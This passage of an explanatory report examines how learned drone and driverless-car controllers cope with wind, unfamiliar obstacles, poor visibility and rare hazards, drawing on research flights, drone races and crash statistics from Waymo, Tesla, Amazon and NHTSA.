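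Learning can also tune a classical controller. In *End-to-end QP-based policies*, Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used simulated flights in random winds to tune a controller that solves a small optimisation problem 45 times a second. In five real flights in a 5 m/s crosswind, the learned version brought a Crazyflie drone to its target faster than two hand-tuned versions did and settled exactly on it, while the others stayed slightly off. Part of the gain may come from the wind estimator, which they tuned only in the learned version.

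So learned control does not have a general advantage in wind. Neural-Fly provides the best evidence for learning, because O'Connell and colleagues compared it with strong adaptive controllers on a real aircraft. Its learned part is a small addition to a classical design.

### From laboratory fans to weather

A laboratory fan usually produces a fairly steady stream of air from a known direction. Outdoors, wind curls around buildings and trees and can push harder on one side of a drone than on the other, which tips it as well as moving it. Huang's simulator leaves out this tipping because it applies the wind at the drone's centre, and WAND's model leaves it out too. WAND's simulated wind is the same everywhere at any moment, so it has no sheltered spots or eddies behind obstacles.

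Sudden gusts also leave little time to react. If a gust accelerates a drone at 5 m/s² and the controller takes 0.3 seconds to cancel it, the drone has moved about 0.2 metres and is drifting at 1.5 m/s. That is harmless in an open field, but GustPilot's drone passed within 10 centimetres of some gate frames.

O'Connell and colleagues also tested Neural-Fly outdoors in wind of up to 4.9 m/s, much milder than in their tunnel tests. Its average error was 7.5 centimetres, compared with 3.7 centimetres in the tunnel at 4.2 m/s. Part of the difference is probably due to satellite positioning, which is less precise than the motion capture used in the tunnel. O'Connell and colleagues report no outdoor comparison with the other controllers. RAPTOR flew in stronger outdoor wind, but the measurements from those flights are missing.

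Neural-Fly, RAPTOR, GustPilot and WAND report no flights in rain or with ice on the propellers. Ice reduces thrust and adds weight. If it cut the thrust of Neural-Fly's drone by 30% and added 10% to its weight, the drone's maximum thrust would fall from 2.2 to 1.4 times its weight, and the sideways push it could resist would fall from about twice its weight to about its weight. RAPTOR's flights with mismatched propellers are the closest evidence, since uneven ice would also make the rotors produce different amounts of thrust. But those propellers stayed the same throughout each flight, whereas ice can keep building up until the drone can no longer hold its height.

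## Can drones that steer by camera handle unfamiliar places and obstacles?

Vision-based policies have to choose where to fly as well as keep the drone in the air. The best have flown at moderate speed in clear air through forests and ruins that look very different from their training simulator. Many of the known crashes of vision-based policies involve obstacles that the camera captured too late or not at all.

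### From a depth image to a flight path

Developers train most of these policies in simulation, where the program knows where every obstacle is. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, described an early and influential version, in which a network learned by copying a planning program:

1. The planning program had a complete 3D map of the simulated course and unlimited computing time. It searched for many collision-free paths covering the next second of flight.
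2. The network received only what a real drone can measure or be told: a depth image, its own velocity and tilt, and the direction in which it should fly. It output three candidate paths, each with an estimated risk of collision.
3. Training moved the network's candidates towards the best paths that the program had found.

The three candidates avoid the problem ALVINN had at a fork in the road. If a tree stands straight ahead, the program finds good paths to the left and right of the tree. A network that could output only one path might learn the average of the two, which goes through the tree.

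In flight, the drone follows the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. The network replanned about 24 times a second on the drone's own computer. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to output velocity commands, which an ordinary commercial drone can follow. They used the network to fly a drone around obstacles outdoors without retraining it.

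Planning without building a map saves time. On the same desktop processor, Loquercio's network took about 10 milliseconds to turn an image into a plan, while FastPlanner, a modular system that builds a map first, took 65. At 10 m/s, a drone travels 0.1 metres in 10 milliseconds and 0.65 metres in 65. FastPlanner can also need two or three views of an obstacle before adding it to the map.

### Why depth carries over better than colour

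A colour image varies with an object's surface colour, the light and the season as well as its shape. Simulators get those other details wrong, and a network can learn to depend on them. A depth image leaves them out, so a crude simulated cylinder and a real tree trunk look much alike.

Real depth images have errors of their own. A stereo depth camera finds the same point in the images from two lenses and measures how far it has shifted between them:

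$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

Here *Z* is the distance to the point, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the lenses and *d* the shift in pixels. With *f* = 400 and *B* = 0.05 metres, a pole 5 metres away shifts by 4 pixels. A matching error of up to a quarter of a pixel gives an estimated distance of 4.7 to 5.3 metres. For a pole 10 metres away, the same error gives 8.9 to 11.4 metres. Where the software finds no match, as on a blank wall, the depth image has a hole.

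Loquercio and colleagues put these flaws into the training data by running a stereo-matching program on pairs of simulated images instead of giving the network the simulator's perfect distances. They then tested the network in simulation against a single pole 6 metres ahead. With stereo depth, it succeeded as often as with perfect depth at lower speeds and about 10% less often at 10 m/s. FastPlanner completed every run at 5 m/s with perfect depth and none with stereo depth.

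Every method in that test received depth, so the test does not measure how much worse a colour-based policy would have done. The evidence for depth over colour was that simulated depth images resembled real depth images more closely than simulated colour images resembled real colour images.

Policies can also fly drones using ordinary video. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) describes a network that compares the drone's camera view with a picture taken at the goal. After training only in simulation, it succeeded in 21 of 25 flights in a real indoor arena, although 30.5% of the received video frames were dropped. On successful flights, the drone stopped an average of 12 centimetres from the goal. However, it started only about 3 metres from the goal on average, and the network ran on a powerful workstation on the ground.

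Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, tried to make networks ignore the scenery in colour images. They trained drones on a human pilot's flights towards a target, using liquid networks, which are small networks with memory whose units respond faster or more slowly depending on their input. Liquid networks trained in a summer forest still found the target in other seasons and in urban surroundings. The comparison networks did less well, and the team concluded that the liquid networks had learned to attend to the target instead of the background. Flying to a visible target is easier than threading through obstacles, so the result concerns changes of scenery more than unknown obstacles.

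### Forests, snow and ruins

In the 2021 study, Loquercio and colleagues trained the network on simple simulated trees, cylinders and cubes, then made 56 real flights in places that were not in its training data. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 5 metres of its goal without crashing.

In forests and on snowy mountain slopes, the drone never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. At 7 m/s it completed eight of ten flights. It failed twice because it was turning so fast that an obstacle entered the camera's view very late. At 10 m/s it succeeded in 60% of flights, and most failures occurred near openings less than a metre wide. Among ruins, a derailed train and other large structures, it completed all 19 flights at 3 to 7 m/s.

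It also flew out of a hangar through a gap of about 0.8 metres in all six attempts. A commercial drone, the Skydio R1, failed all three of its attempts, twice by stopping in front of the gap. The comparison is loose because the Skydio was following a person through the gap and the testers could not set its speed. Stopping at a gap that narrow is also a reasonable design choice for a commercial product.

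These drones coped much better with unfamiliar shapes than the driving models did in Fail2Drive. The task probably explains much of the difference. In training, the drones had to avoid every solid shape, and their depth images contained no colour or lettering to use as a shortcut. A car has to pass close to some objects, stop for others and obey signs. Having distance data does not by itself prevent shortcuts, since TransFuser++ drove into obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data.

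### What races show about familiar tracks

Swift, the best-known learned drone, flew on a track its developers had studied in detail. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced it against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates, with three laps per race. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest time was half a second faster than the best human time.

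Swift is only partly learned, so it is not an end-to-end controller in the sense used for cars. One network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and conventional software uses them with motion data and a map of the track to estimate the drone's position. A second network, trained in simulation with reinforcement learning, turns that estimate into thrust and rotation commands. Kaufmann and colleagues also recorded flights on the real track and used them to correct the simulator's errors.

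Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it could not avoid the other drone or slow down to protect a lead. It had no training in recovering after a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked. Kaufmann and colleagues warned that the system could fail if the lighting made the track look different from its training data.

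Races in Abu Dhabi have since tested such systems outside the laboratories where they were developed. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won the 2025 competition and beat the times of three former human world champions. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, it flew two laps past 11 gates in 16.56 seconds with one camera and a motion sensor, reaching about 102 km/h. Its control network, like Swift's, receives an estimate of the drone's position and motion instead of images.

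The next championship, in January 2026, exposed weaknesses much like those Kaufmann's team had listed. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds, by the team TII Racing. In the best-of-nine final, TII's drone and the human pilot MinChan Kim won four races each. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and did not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, told the newspaper that lighting absent from training can affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the aircraft loses control. In a separate race among four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and one finished.

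A race track has marked gates in fixed places, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence that a drone can handle forests or building sites. Races do show how quickly other aircraft can disrupt a system that flies very well alone.

### A learned policy with a safety filter

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical check to a learned policy. The network receives a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, the drone's velocity, tilt and previous command, and the direction and height of the goal. A memory component combines these readings over time. The network outputs a total thrust and a desired tilt and heading 100 times a second.

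Zhang and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, using 1,000 simulated drones among stationary trees and cylinders. They rewarded progress along the shortest route around the obstacles, because rewarding progress in a straight line towards the goal would draw the drone into dead ends. They also penalised flying too fast towards an obstacle. The complete map is needed only to calculate these rewards during training, and the drone flies without it.

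In flight, a filter checks each command against the nearest obstacle point in the depth data. If **r** is the drone's position relative to that point and *r*_safe the distance it must keep, the filter requires

$$B=\lVert\mathbf r\rVert^2-r_{\text{safe}}^2,\qquad \ddot B+\alpha_1\dot B+\alpha_0B\ge 0$$

*B* is positive while the drone is far enough away, and the dots denote its first and second time derivatives. The inequality limits how quickly *B* may shrink, and the limit tightens as the drone nears the obstacle. This in turn limits the drone's acceleration, and the filter picks the permitted acceleration closest to the network's command. This takes about 0.09 milliseconds.

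Suppose *r*_safe is 0.5 metres, both α values are 4 (invented for this example), and the drone flies straight at a pole at 5 m/s. At 10 metres from the pole, the filter lets the drone hold its speed. At 6 metres, the filter makes it brake at 3.9 m/s² or more. But if the pole first appears at 1.5 metres, the filter requires only 0.7 m/s² of braking, although the drone would need 12.5 m/s² to stop in time. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the drone's distance and speed were already within the safe range when the obstacle came into view.

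The table shows the percentage of successful flights in eight simulated scenes not used in training. Each figure is based on 400 flights.

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for straight-line progress | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Reward for progress along the shortest route | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| The same, plus the reward for safe speed | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
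| The same, plus the filter in flight | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

The filter helped most at 7 m/s, and it changed about 13% of commands in complex scenes. Still, a quarter of flights failed at 7 m/s and more than half at 9 m/s, so the paper's description "provably safe" applies more to the formula than to the aircraft. Not all failures were crashes. At 3 m/s, drones tended to get stuck among obstacles, partly because the filter held them back.

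In another 16 unseen scenes, the full system succeeded in 96% of flights at 5 m/s, compared with 56% for the best rival learned policy and under 1% for the classical Ego-Planner. Zhang and colleagues think one rival, NavRL, did badly because its training scenes were much tidier than the test scenes, so part of the gap reflects what each policy trained on.

The drone did better in real flights than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues flew it ten times at each of three speeds in each of four indoor layouts. It completed every flight in the two easier layouts. In the two hardest, it failed one and two of its ten flights at 7 m/s, and at 5 m/s it failed once, in the hardest layout. Outdoors, a version trained for higher speeds and sparser obstacles averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 metres of forest.

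Moving obstacles were a harder test because the training contained none. The policy succeeded in 64% of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles. In the real world, it completed all ten flights against one obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, about a third of walking pace. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and a test with one slow obstacle is weak evidence of how the policy would handle a cyclist or a bird.

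Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures in simulation mainly to obstacles that approached from the sensor's blind spots. The filter could not help in those cases because it gets its obstacle points from the same depth camera the network uses. Its published formula also uses only the drone's own velocity, so it treats moving obstacles as stationary.

### Flying where the camera does not look

The way a quadrotor moves makes its blind spots worse. It tilts forwards to accelerate, and a fixed camera tilts with it. Accelerating at 5 m/s² takes a tilt of about 27 degrees. A typical depth camera covers 29 degrees above and below its centre line, so the horizon ends up almost at the top edge of the image. A drone can also slide sideways into space that a forward-facing camera has never covered.

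*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) attributes most collisions of simulation-trained policies in tight spaces to motion in directions the camera does not cover. The researchers changed the training reward to keep the drone facing the way it flies, discourage sideways motion and slow it near obstacles. Performance improved significantly among stationary obstacles. It also improved among moving obstacles, but that gain was not statistically significant across the whole set of tests, possibly because facing forwards does not help the drone avoid objects coming from the side or behind.

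Other recent outdoor flights have been slow or short. *From Field to Planning* (2026) describes a planner that flew indoors among pedestrians, with its speed capped at 1.6 m/s for their safety, and then through a forest. *PILOT* (2026) reports a flight of about 15 metres through woodland by a policy with no real-world training. It presents its indoor flight as a demonstration of feasibility, not a guarantee of robustness. Together with the 2021 flights, these results are strong evidence that policies trained in simulation can get through unfamiliar woodland, but there are too few flights to estimate a crash rate.

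### Fog, darkness, wires and glass

The real places that Loquercio's and Zhang's teams describe include thick vegetation and snow on the ground, but not fog, falling rain, dust or darkness. A policy that handles new shapes well may still fail in those conditions, because they damage the depth image.

Thin fog should matter less to a slow drone than to a car. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a tree 5 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast. An aircraft flying at 30 m/s has to see much further ahead. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it needs 1.4 seconds to move 5 metres out of the way, and it travels 42 metres in that time. The same fog leaves 8% of the contrast at that distance. Even in clear air, the stereo camera in the earlier example would have to measure a shift of half a pixel at 42 metres.

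Wires are difficult at any speed. With that camera, a cable one centimetre thick and 5 metres away is less than one pixel wide. If the software shrinks a 640-pixel-wide image to 100 pixels, the width Zhang's network receives, the cable covers about an eighth of a pixel. A horizontal wire also looks the same along its whole length, so software that compares images from two side-by-side lenses cannot tell which points match. Clean glass gives a false reading instead of a missing one, because the cameras match whatever lies behind the pane or reflects in it, and the depth image shows open space.

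Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. They attract interest mainly because darkness and motion blur degrade ordinary camera images. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) reports that a drone with an event camera avoided an obstacle smoothly under varying light. All the real flights took place in one room with one stationary obstacle, so they don't show whether the drone could fly between buildings at night.

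### What delivery drones have hit

Commercial delivery drones fly far more often than research aircraft and in more varied places. Amazon's Prime Air service makes nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Its MK30 drone takes off vertically on six propellers, then cruises like an aeroplane at about 30 m/s. The MK30 is not known to use an end-to-end learned controller, so its accidents can show which hazards drones meet in service but not how a learned policy would handle them.

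On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones shut off their own motors in the air within minutes of each other at the company's test range in Oregon, one at 66 metres and the other at 56. Faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register a landing, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal that draws on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board. According to the report, a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

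Whether rain played a part is now disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of one crash's record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention rain. It is safest to conclude that the update caused the false altitude and that rain is unproven as the trigger.

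Bloomberg's sources also said that the previous model had two metal switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground, and that its software treated the drone as landed only when two of three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company called it irresponsible to assume that they would have prevented the crashes, and said it now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. Dust is a better-supported hazard for these sensors, since Amazon said that dust around its Phoenix site could, in extremely rare cases, lead to inaccurate altitude data.

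The clearest case of an unexpected obstacle happened in fine weather on 1 October 2025, when two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same stationary crane near Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB record, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), lists daylight, calm air and 10 miles of visibility. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstructions at about 6:58 a.m. and found none. The crane's crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, at an estimated height of 46 to 50 metres, and the second at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports (2025) on the second aircraft.

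Amazon's procedure relied on two scans a day, so a crane that went up between scans could stand on the route for hours before the next one. The MK30 also has onboard perception, and FLYING describes it as able to make an emergency landing when it encounters an obstacle. The record does not show whether either drone detected the crane. The second collision is harder to excuse than the first because it happened nine minutes later, which was enough time to stop other flights on the route if the loss of the first drone had raised an alarm.

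Cables are a recurring problem. In November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a garden in Waco, Texas, and landed safely with damaged propellers. On 20 November 2026 another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. A resident told local television that the drone had been under the wire before it rose. The US Federal Aviation Administration is investigating.

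Both drones struck the cable on the way up. A learned policy with a single forward-facing camera, like those in the forest flights, would have trouble avoiding the same accident because the wire would be very thin and outside the camera's view.

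## Which hazards threaten safety most, and how firm is the ranking?

A controller may handle a hazard badly and still do little harm, because the vehicle seldom meets that hazard or because the failures are minor. The threat from a hazard is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{threat}=\text{encounters per mile}\times\text{chance of failure per encounter}\times\text{harm per failure}$$

This table uses invented figures for a driverless car.

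| Hazard | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash per encounter | Serious injuries per crash | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly parked car in a side street | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Low sun shining into the cameras | 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Stopped vehicle in dense fog | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The car meets a badly parked car 2,000 times as often as a stopped vehicle in fog and has ten times as many crashes with parked cars, but the crashes in fog cause two and a half times as many serious injuries. If the chance of a crash in fog were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 50, the threat from fog would fall to 0.00125 and the parked car would rank first. A fourfold error in one column is enough to reverse the order, and few real estimates are accurate to within a factor of four.

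Simulator and laboratory tests mostly measure the chance of failure, the second of the three quantities. Crash records combine all three, and separating them requires mileage figures that hardly anyone publishes.

### Matching automated crashes with human ones

The main study to compare conditions on real roads is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). It draws on 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation, roughly half of them Level 4 and half Level 2, and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven cars from California's state records. The main analysis matched each of 548 Level 4 crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars from the same place, or a similar one within five miles, and from the same type of road, day of the week and time of day. A regression then estimated which features set the automated crash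 apart from its five matches.

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio, automated to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Vehicle turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Vehicle going straight | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |
| Vehicle leaving the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |

The first figure means that the odds of a crash having happened at dawn or dusk, rather than at another time, were about five times as high for automated cars as for human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared only crashes and had no record of the miles driven without one, so the figure does not show that an automated car is five times as likely as a person to crash at dusk, although the study's abstract suggests that reading.

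Suppose human drivers in a city have 1,000 crashes, 50 of them at dawn or dusk, and a robotaxi fleet covering the same distance has 200, 43 of them at dawn or dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 50 to 950 for the human drivers and 43 to 157 for the robotaxis. The odds ratio is about 5.2, even though the robotaxis had fewer crashes at dawn or dusk than the human drivers.

The dusk result also rests on few crashes. Of the full set of 2,100, 3.5% happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% for human drivers. At the same share, the matched set would include about 19 such crashes. The pattern reversed once Abdel-Aty and Ding separated Level 4 cars and matched them. Matching by time of day should remove most of the difference in light, so what remains may come partly from the season, or from companies recording "dusk" where a police officer would record "daylight".

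Human driving may have affected the results too. A person was driving the Level 4 car in 72% of the crashes where it ran into the back of another vehicle, and Abdel-Aty and Ding do not mention removing such crashes from the matched set. Their Californian reports end in June 2023, and the software has changed a great deal since.

The study suggests that cameras and detection software adjust poorly to fast-changing light, shadows and reflections. This explanation fits the Tesla glare crashes that NHTSA is investigating, but the study did not test it. The study attributes the low figure in rain to radar and the combination of several sensors. However, the figure would also be low if companies kept their test cars off the road on wet days, whatever sensors the cars carried.

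### Newer and larger records

Later work has not confirmed turning as a special weakness. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled 2,450 crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies running automated vehicles. A language model sorted the written accounts into the crash types that federal statisticians use for human drivers. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of the driverless crashes as of the human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

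Jang does not try to reconcile this with the 2024 study, which covered every kind of turn and was not limited to driverless operation. The new turning result also depends on a language model's crash types, which agreed with the companies' coded fields in about 74% of the cases Jang could check. Turns across a path could not be checked this way, so Jang also counted every left turn or U-turn in the coded fields as a turn across a path. The robotaxis' share of these crashes stayed below the human share in the main comparisons, but it was 1.24 times the human share after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the roads where robotaxis drive. Turning may therefore be harder or easier for these cars than for people.

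A study of shares cannot show how often anyone crashes, because that requires mileage data. Among driverless operators, only Waymo publishes enough of it, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In the underlying study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read accounts of 977 incidents and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

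Teoh and colleagues found that 26 of the 64 crashes (41%) happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. Whether this makes night a weak spot for Waymo depends on how much it drives at night. If half its miles were in the dark, its crash rate at night was about a third lower than by day. If only a quarter were, its crash rate at night was about twice the daytime rate. Waymo's actual share of night miles is not public, and Teoh and colleagues warn against reading the crash shares as risks.

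Only two of the 64 crashes happened on a wet road. Even with exact wet-road mileage, a count of two is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 crashes.

In its own, much larger comparison, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reduction was greater at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, than in front-to-rear collisions, where it had 88 against 169. These figures rank crash types and give little information about hazards, since a car can hit another from behind in fog or in clear weather. The comparison leaves out motorways, where poor visibility is most dangerous, and Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow.

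The most common robotaxi crash is unrelated to weather. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's count of 1,493 crashes up to June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes with the automation engaged, and in 97% of the rear-end collisions another vehicle had hit it from behind. If hazards were ranked by number of reports, other people's driving would come first and ice and floods would hardly appear.

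Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, found that most of the crashes in NHTSA's driver-assistance records up to July 2024 happened in daylight and clear weather. So did most of those in *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of crash and near-miss videos from social media. But in the videos, the car with driver assistance was more often at fault in rain, on snow or ice, and on unlit roads. Bad weather can make each mile riskier even though most crashes happen in clear weather, because most miles are driven in clear weather. The videos are weak evidence of that added risk, because people choose which crashes to post.

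Harm is also hard to attribute to a single hazard. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) links injury severity in automated-vehicle crashes to the combination of how the vehicles were moving, what the car hit and where. The table should therefore list fog on an empty side street separately from fog on a motorway with a queue ahead.

### What the records leave out

Waymo parks its fleet when forecasters expect floods, so its record leaves out the most dangerous miles and any crashes that would have happened on them. The company also chooses its cities, and 59% of its driverless miles are in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which are both dry and sunny. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same counties partly corrects for the choice of city but not for the parking, since people keep driving through storms. The published crash reductions therefore describe Waymo's service as the company runs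 it and don't show how well its software would drive in a storm.

Crash counts for supervised systems also leave out the failures that drivers correct in time. Drivers probably correct a larger share of failures in some hazards than in others, since they can see fog coming but low sun may dazzle them along with the cameras.

Missing and incomplete reports add to the uncertainty. Tesla had reported 14 crashes of its robotaxis in Austin by February 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Electrek reports that for most of a year Tesla redacted the entire description in every robotaxi crash report it filed, while other operators gave detailed descriptions. Those descriptions also have gaps, since Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts they read.

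The worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from Tesla's own statistics. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla's automated system receives nothing when a crash destroys the car's data link. If fog or glare causes more violent crashes than other hazards do, the missing data would make those conditions look less dangerous than they are.

Companies also write the accounts that researchers rely on. In 26 crashes, the coded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. Jang's language model, using the companies' text, classified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

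Counting tows is a simple way to measure harm, but it can mislead because fleet operators often tow a robotaxi that could still be driven but has lost a sensor or cannot resume on its own. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. When every tow counted as a sign of severity, serious reversing crashes looked ten times as common for robotaxis as for people, but when only the other vehicle's tows counted, no serious reversing crashes remained.

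Empty cars further distort the harm column. About half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, and Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human crashes. Nobody was hurt when a flood swept the Waymo into Salado Creek because the car was empty, but with a family inside, the same failure might have been the worst robotaxi accident on record.

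Crash records also omit harm that occurs without a collision. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

### Why mileage cannot settle rare hazards

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles in some condition without a death. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is *e*^(−λ*n*). Statisticians usually treat a rate as too high to be credible once this chance falls below 5%, which gives the upper limit

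$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda_{\max}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive at least 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death. If fog makes up 1% of driving, the fleet must drive 25 billion miles to collect 250 million in fog. Waymo's total through June 2026 is about a ninetieth of that, and a fleet driving five million miles a week would need 96 years to reach it. A single death in fog would raise the requirement from 250 million fog miles to about 395 million.

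Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock that proving reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to judge its death rate, even with all conditions combined.

The figure of 25 billion miles is approximate. People also crash more in fog, so the fair benchmark is the human death rate in fog, and it takes fewer miles to show that a fleet beats a higher rate. If that rate were three times the average, the fleet would need about 83 million fog miles, which means driving 8.3 billion miles in total. But a large software update can change how a car behaves in fog, and older miles then count for less. Waymo's comparison pools all its versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics.

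Injuries are much more common than deaths, which makes them easier to study. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If 1% of Waymo's 271 million miles were foggy, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate, and Waymo would have had about two at its own average rate. That difference would be large enough to detect, so Waymo could already test its cars' safety in moderately rare weather if it sorted its miles by weather and had a human benchmark for the same conditions. Waymo says the obstacle is often a lack of detailed mileage data for human drivers.

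Even injury crashes are too infrequent to show how dangerous very rare hazards are. If one mile in 100,000 runs through floodwater, Waymo has driven about 2,700 such miles, and the average human driver would be expected to have 0.01 injury crashes over that distance.

### What simulation and staged tests add

A tester can stage an encounter with a stopped vehicle in fog as often as the budget allows. If a car passes 300 varied runs without a crash, the same formula puts its chance of failure below 1% per encounter. At the invented table's rate of half an encounter per million miles, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles to meet 300 such vehicles. The runs need to differ in speed, spacing and fog density, because repeating one simulated scene with the same software adds almost no information.

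This gives the middle quantity in the threat formula. The number of encounters can come from weather records, maps and fleet logs, and the harm from crash statistics for the same impact speed. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the test matches the road, and in the tests on a real Volkswagen, simulated raindrops were a poor guide to real ones.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The method suits the mistakes that kill people today, such as speeding. It cannot reveal mistakes that software makes and people seldom do, because those would not appear in the human crashes. Tech Brew reports that companies also simulate dangerous weather and broken traffic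 equipment, but developers have to think of those hazards first.

Tests that rank hazards directly usually rank only the chance of failure. In Fail2Drive, for example, fully blocked roads were far more likely to cause failure than animals. Rankings of simulated weather also depend on how strong the testers make each effect. The Volkswagen's network failed at milder settings of frost than of smoke, but the third strength of frost may not be as common on real roads as the third strength of smoke.

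Open-loop scores are the least reliable basis for a ranking, because fog hardly lowers the score of a planner that barely uses its cameras. In recordings of blocked roads, the human driver has usually begun to brake by the time the obstacle fills the image, and the model receives that slowing as part of the car's recent motion. It can then plan a stop without recognising the obstacle. If the model were driving, the car would arrive at full speed, without that hint.

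### A provisional order for cars

Poor visibility at speed is the strongest candidate for the most serious hazard to camera-only cars. Low sun is common even in dry places, the cars often encounter it on fast roads, and two of the nine Tesla crashes that NHTSA has counted killed or injured someone. This ranking depends on how often the system drives through glare without trouble, which nobody outside Tesla can estimate.

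Blocked roads and unfamiliar objects probably rank next, and in city driving they may rank first. In closed-loop tests, learned planners fail on these more often than on almost anything else, and every city has roadworks, gates and badly parked lorries. Known real-world collisions with them, such as Waymo's with gates and chains, have been mild. A robotaxi with lidar and radar depends less on lighting, so for it these obstacles very likely outrank glare.

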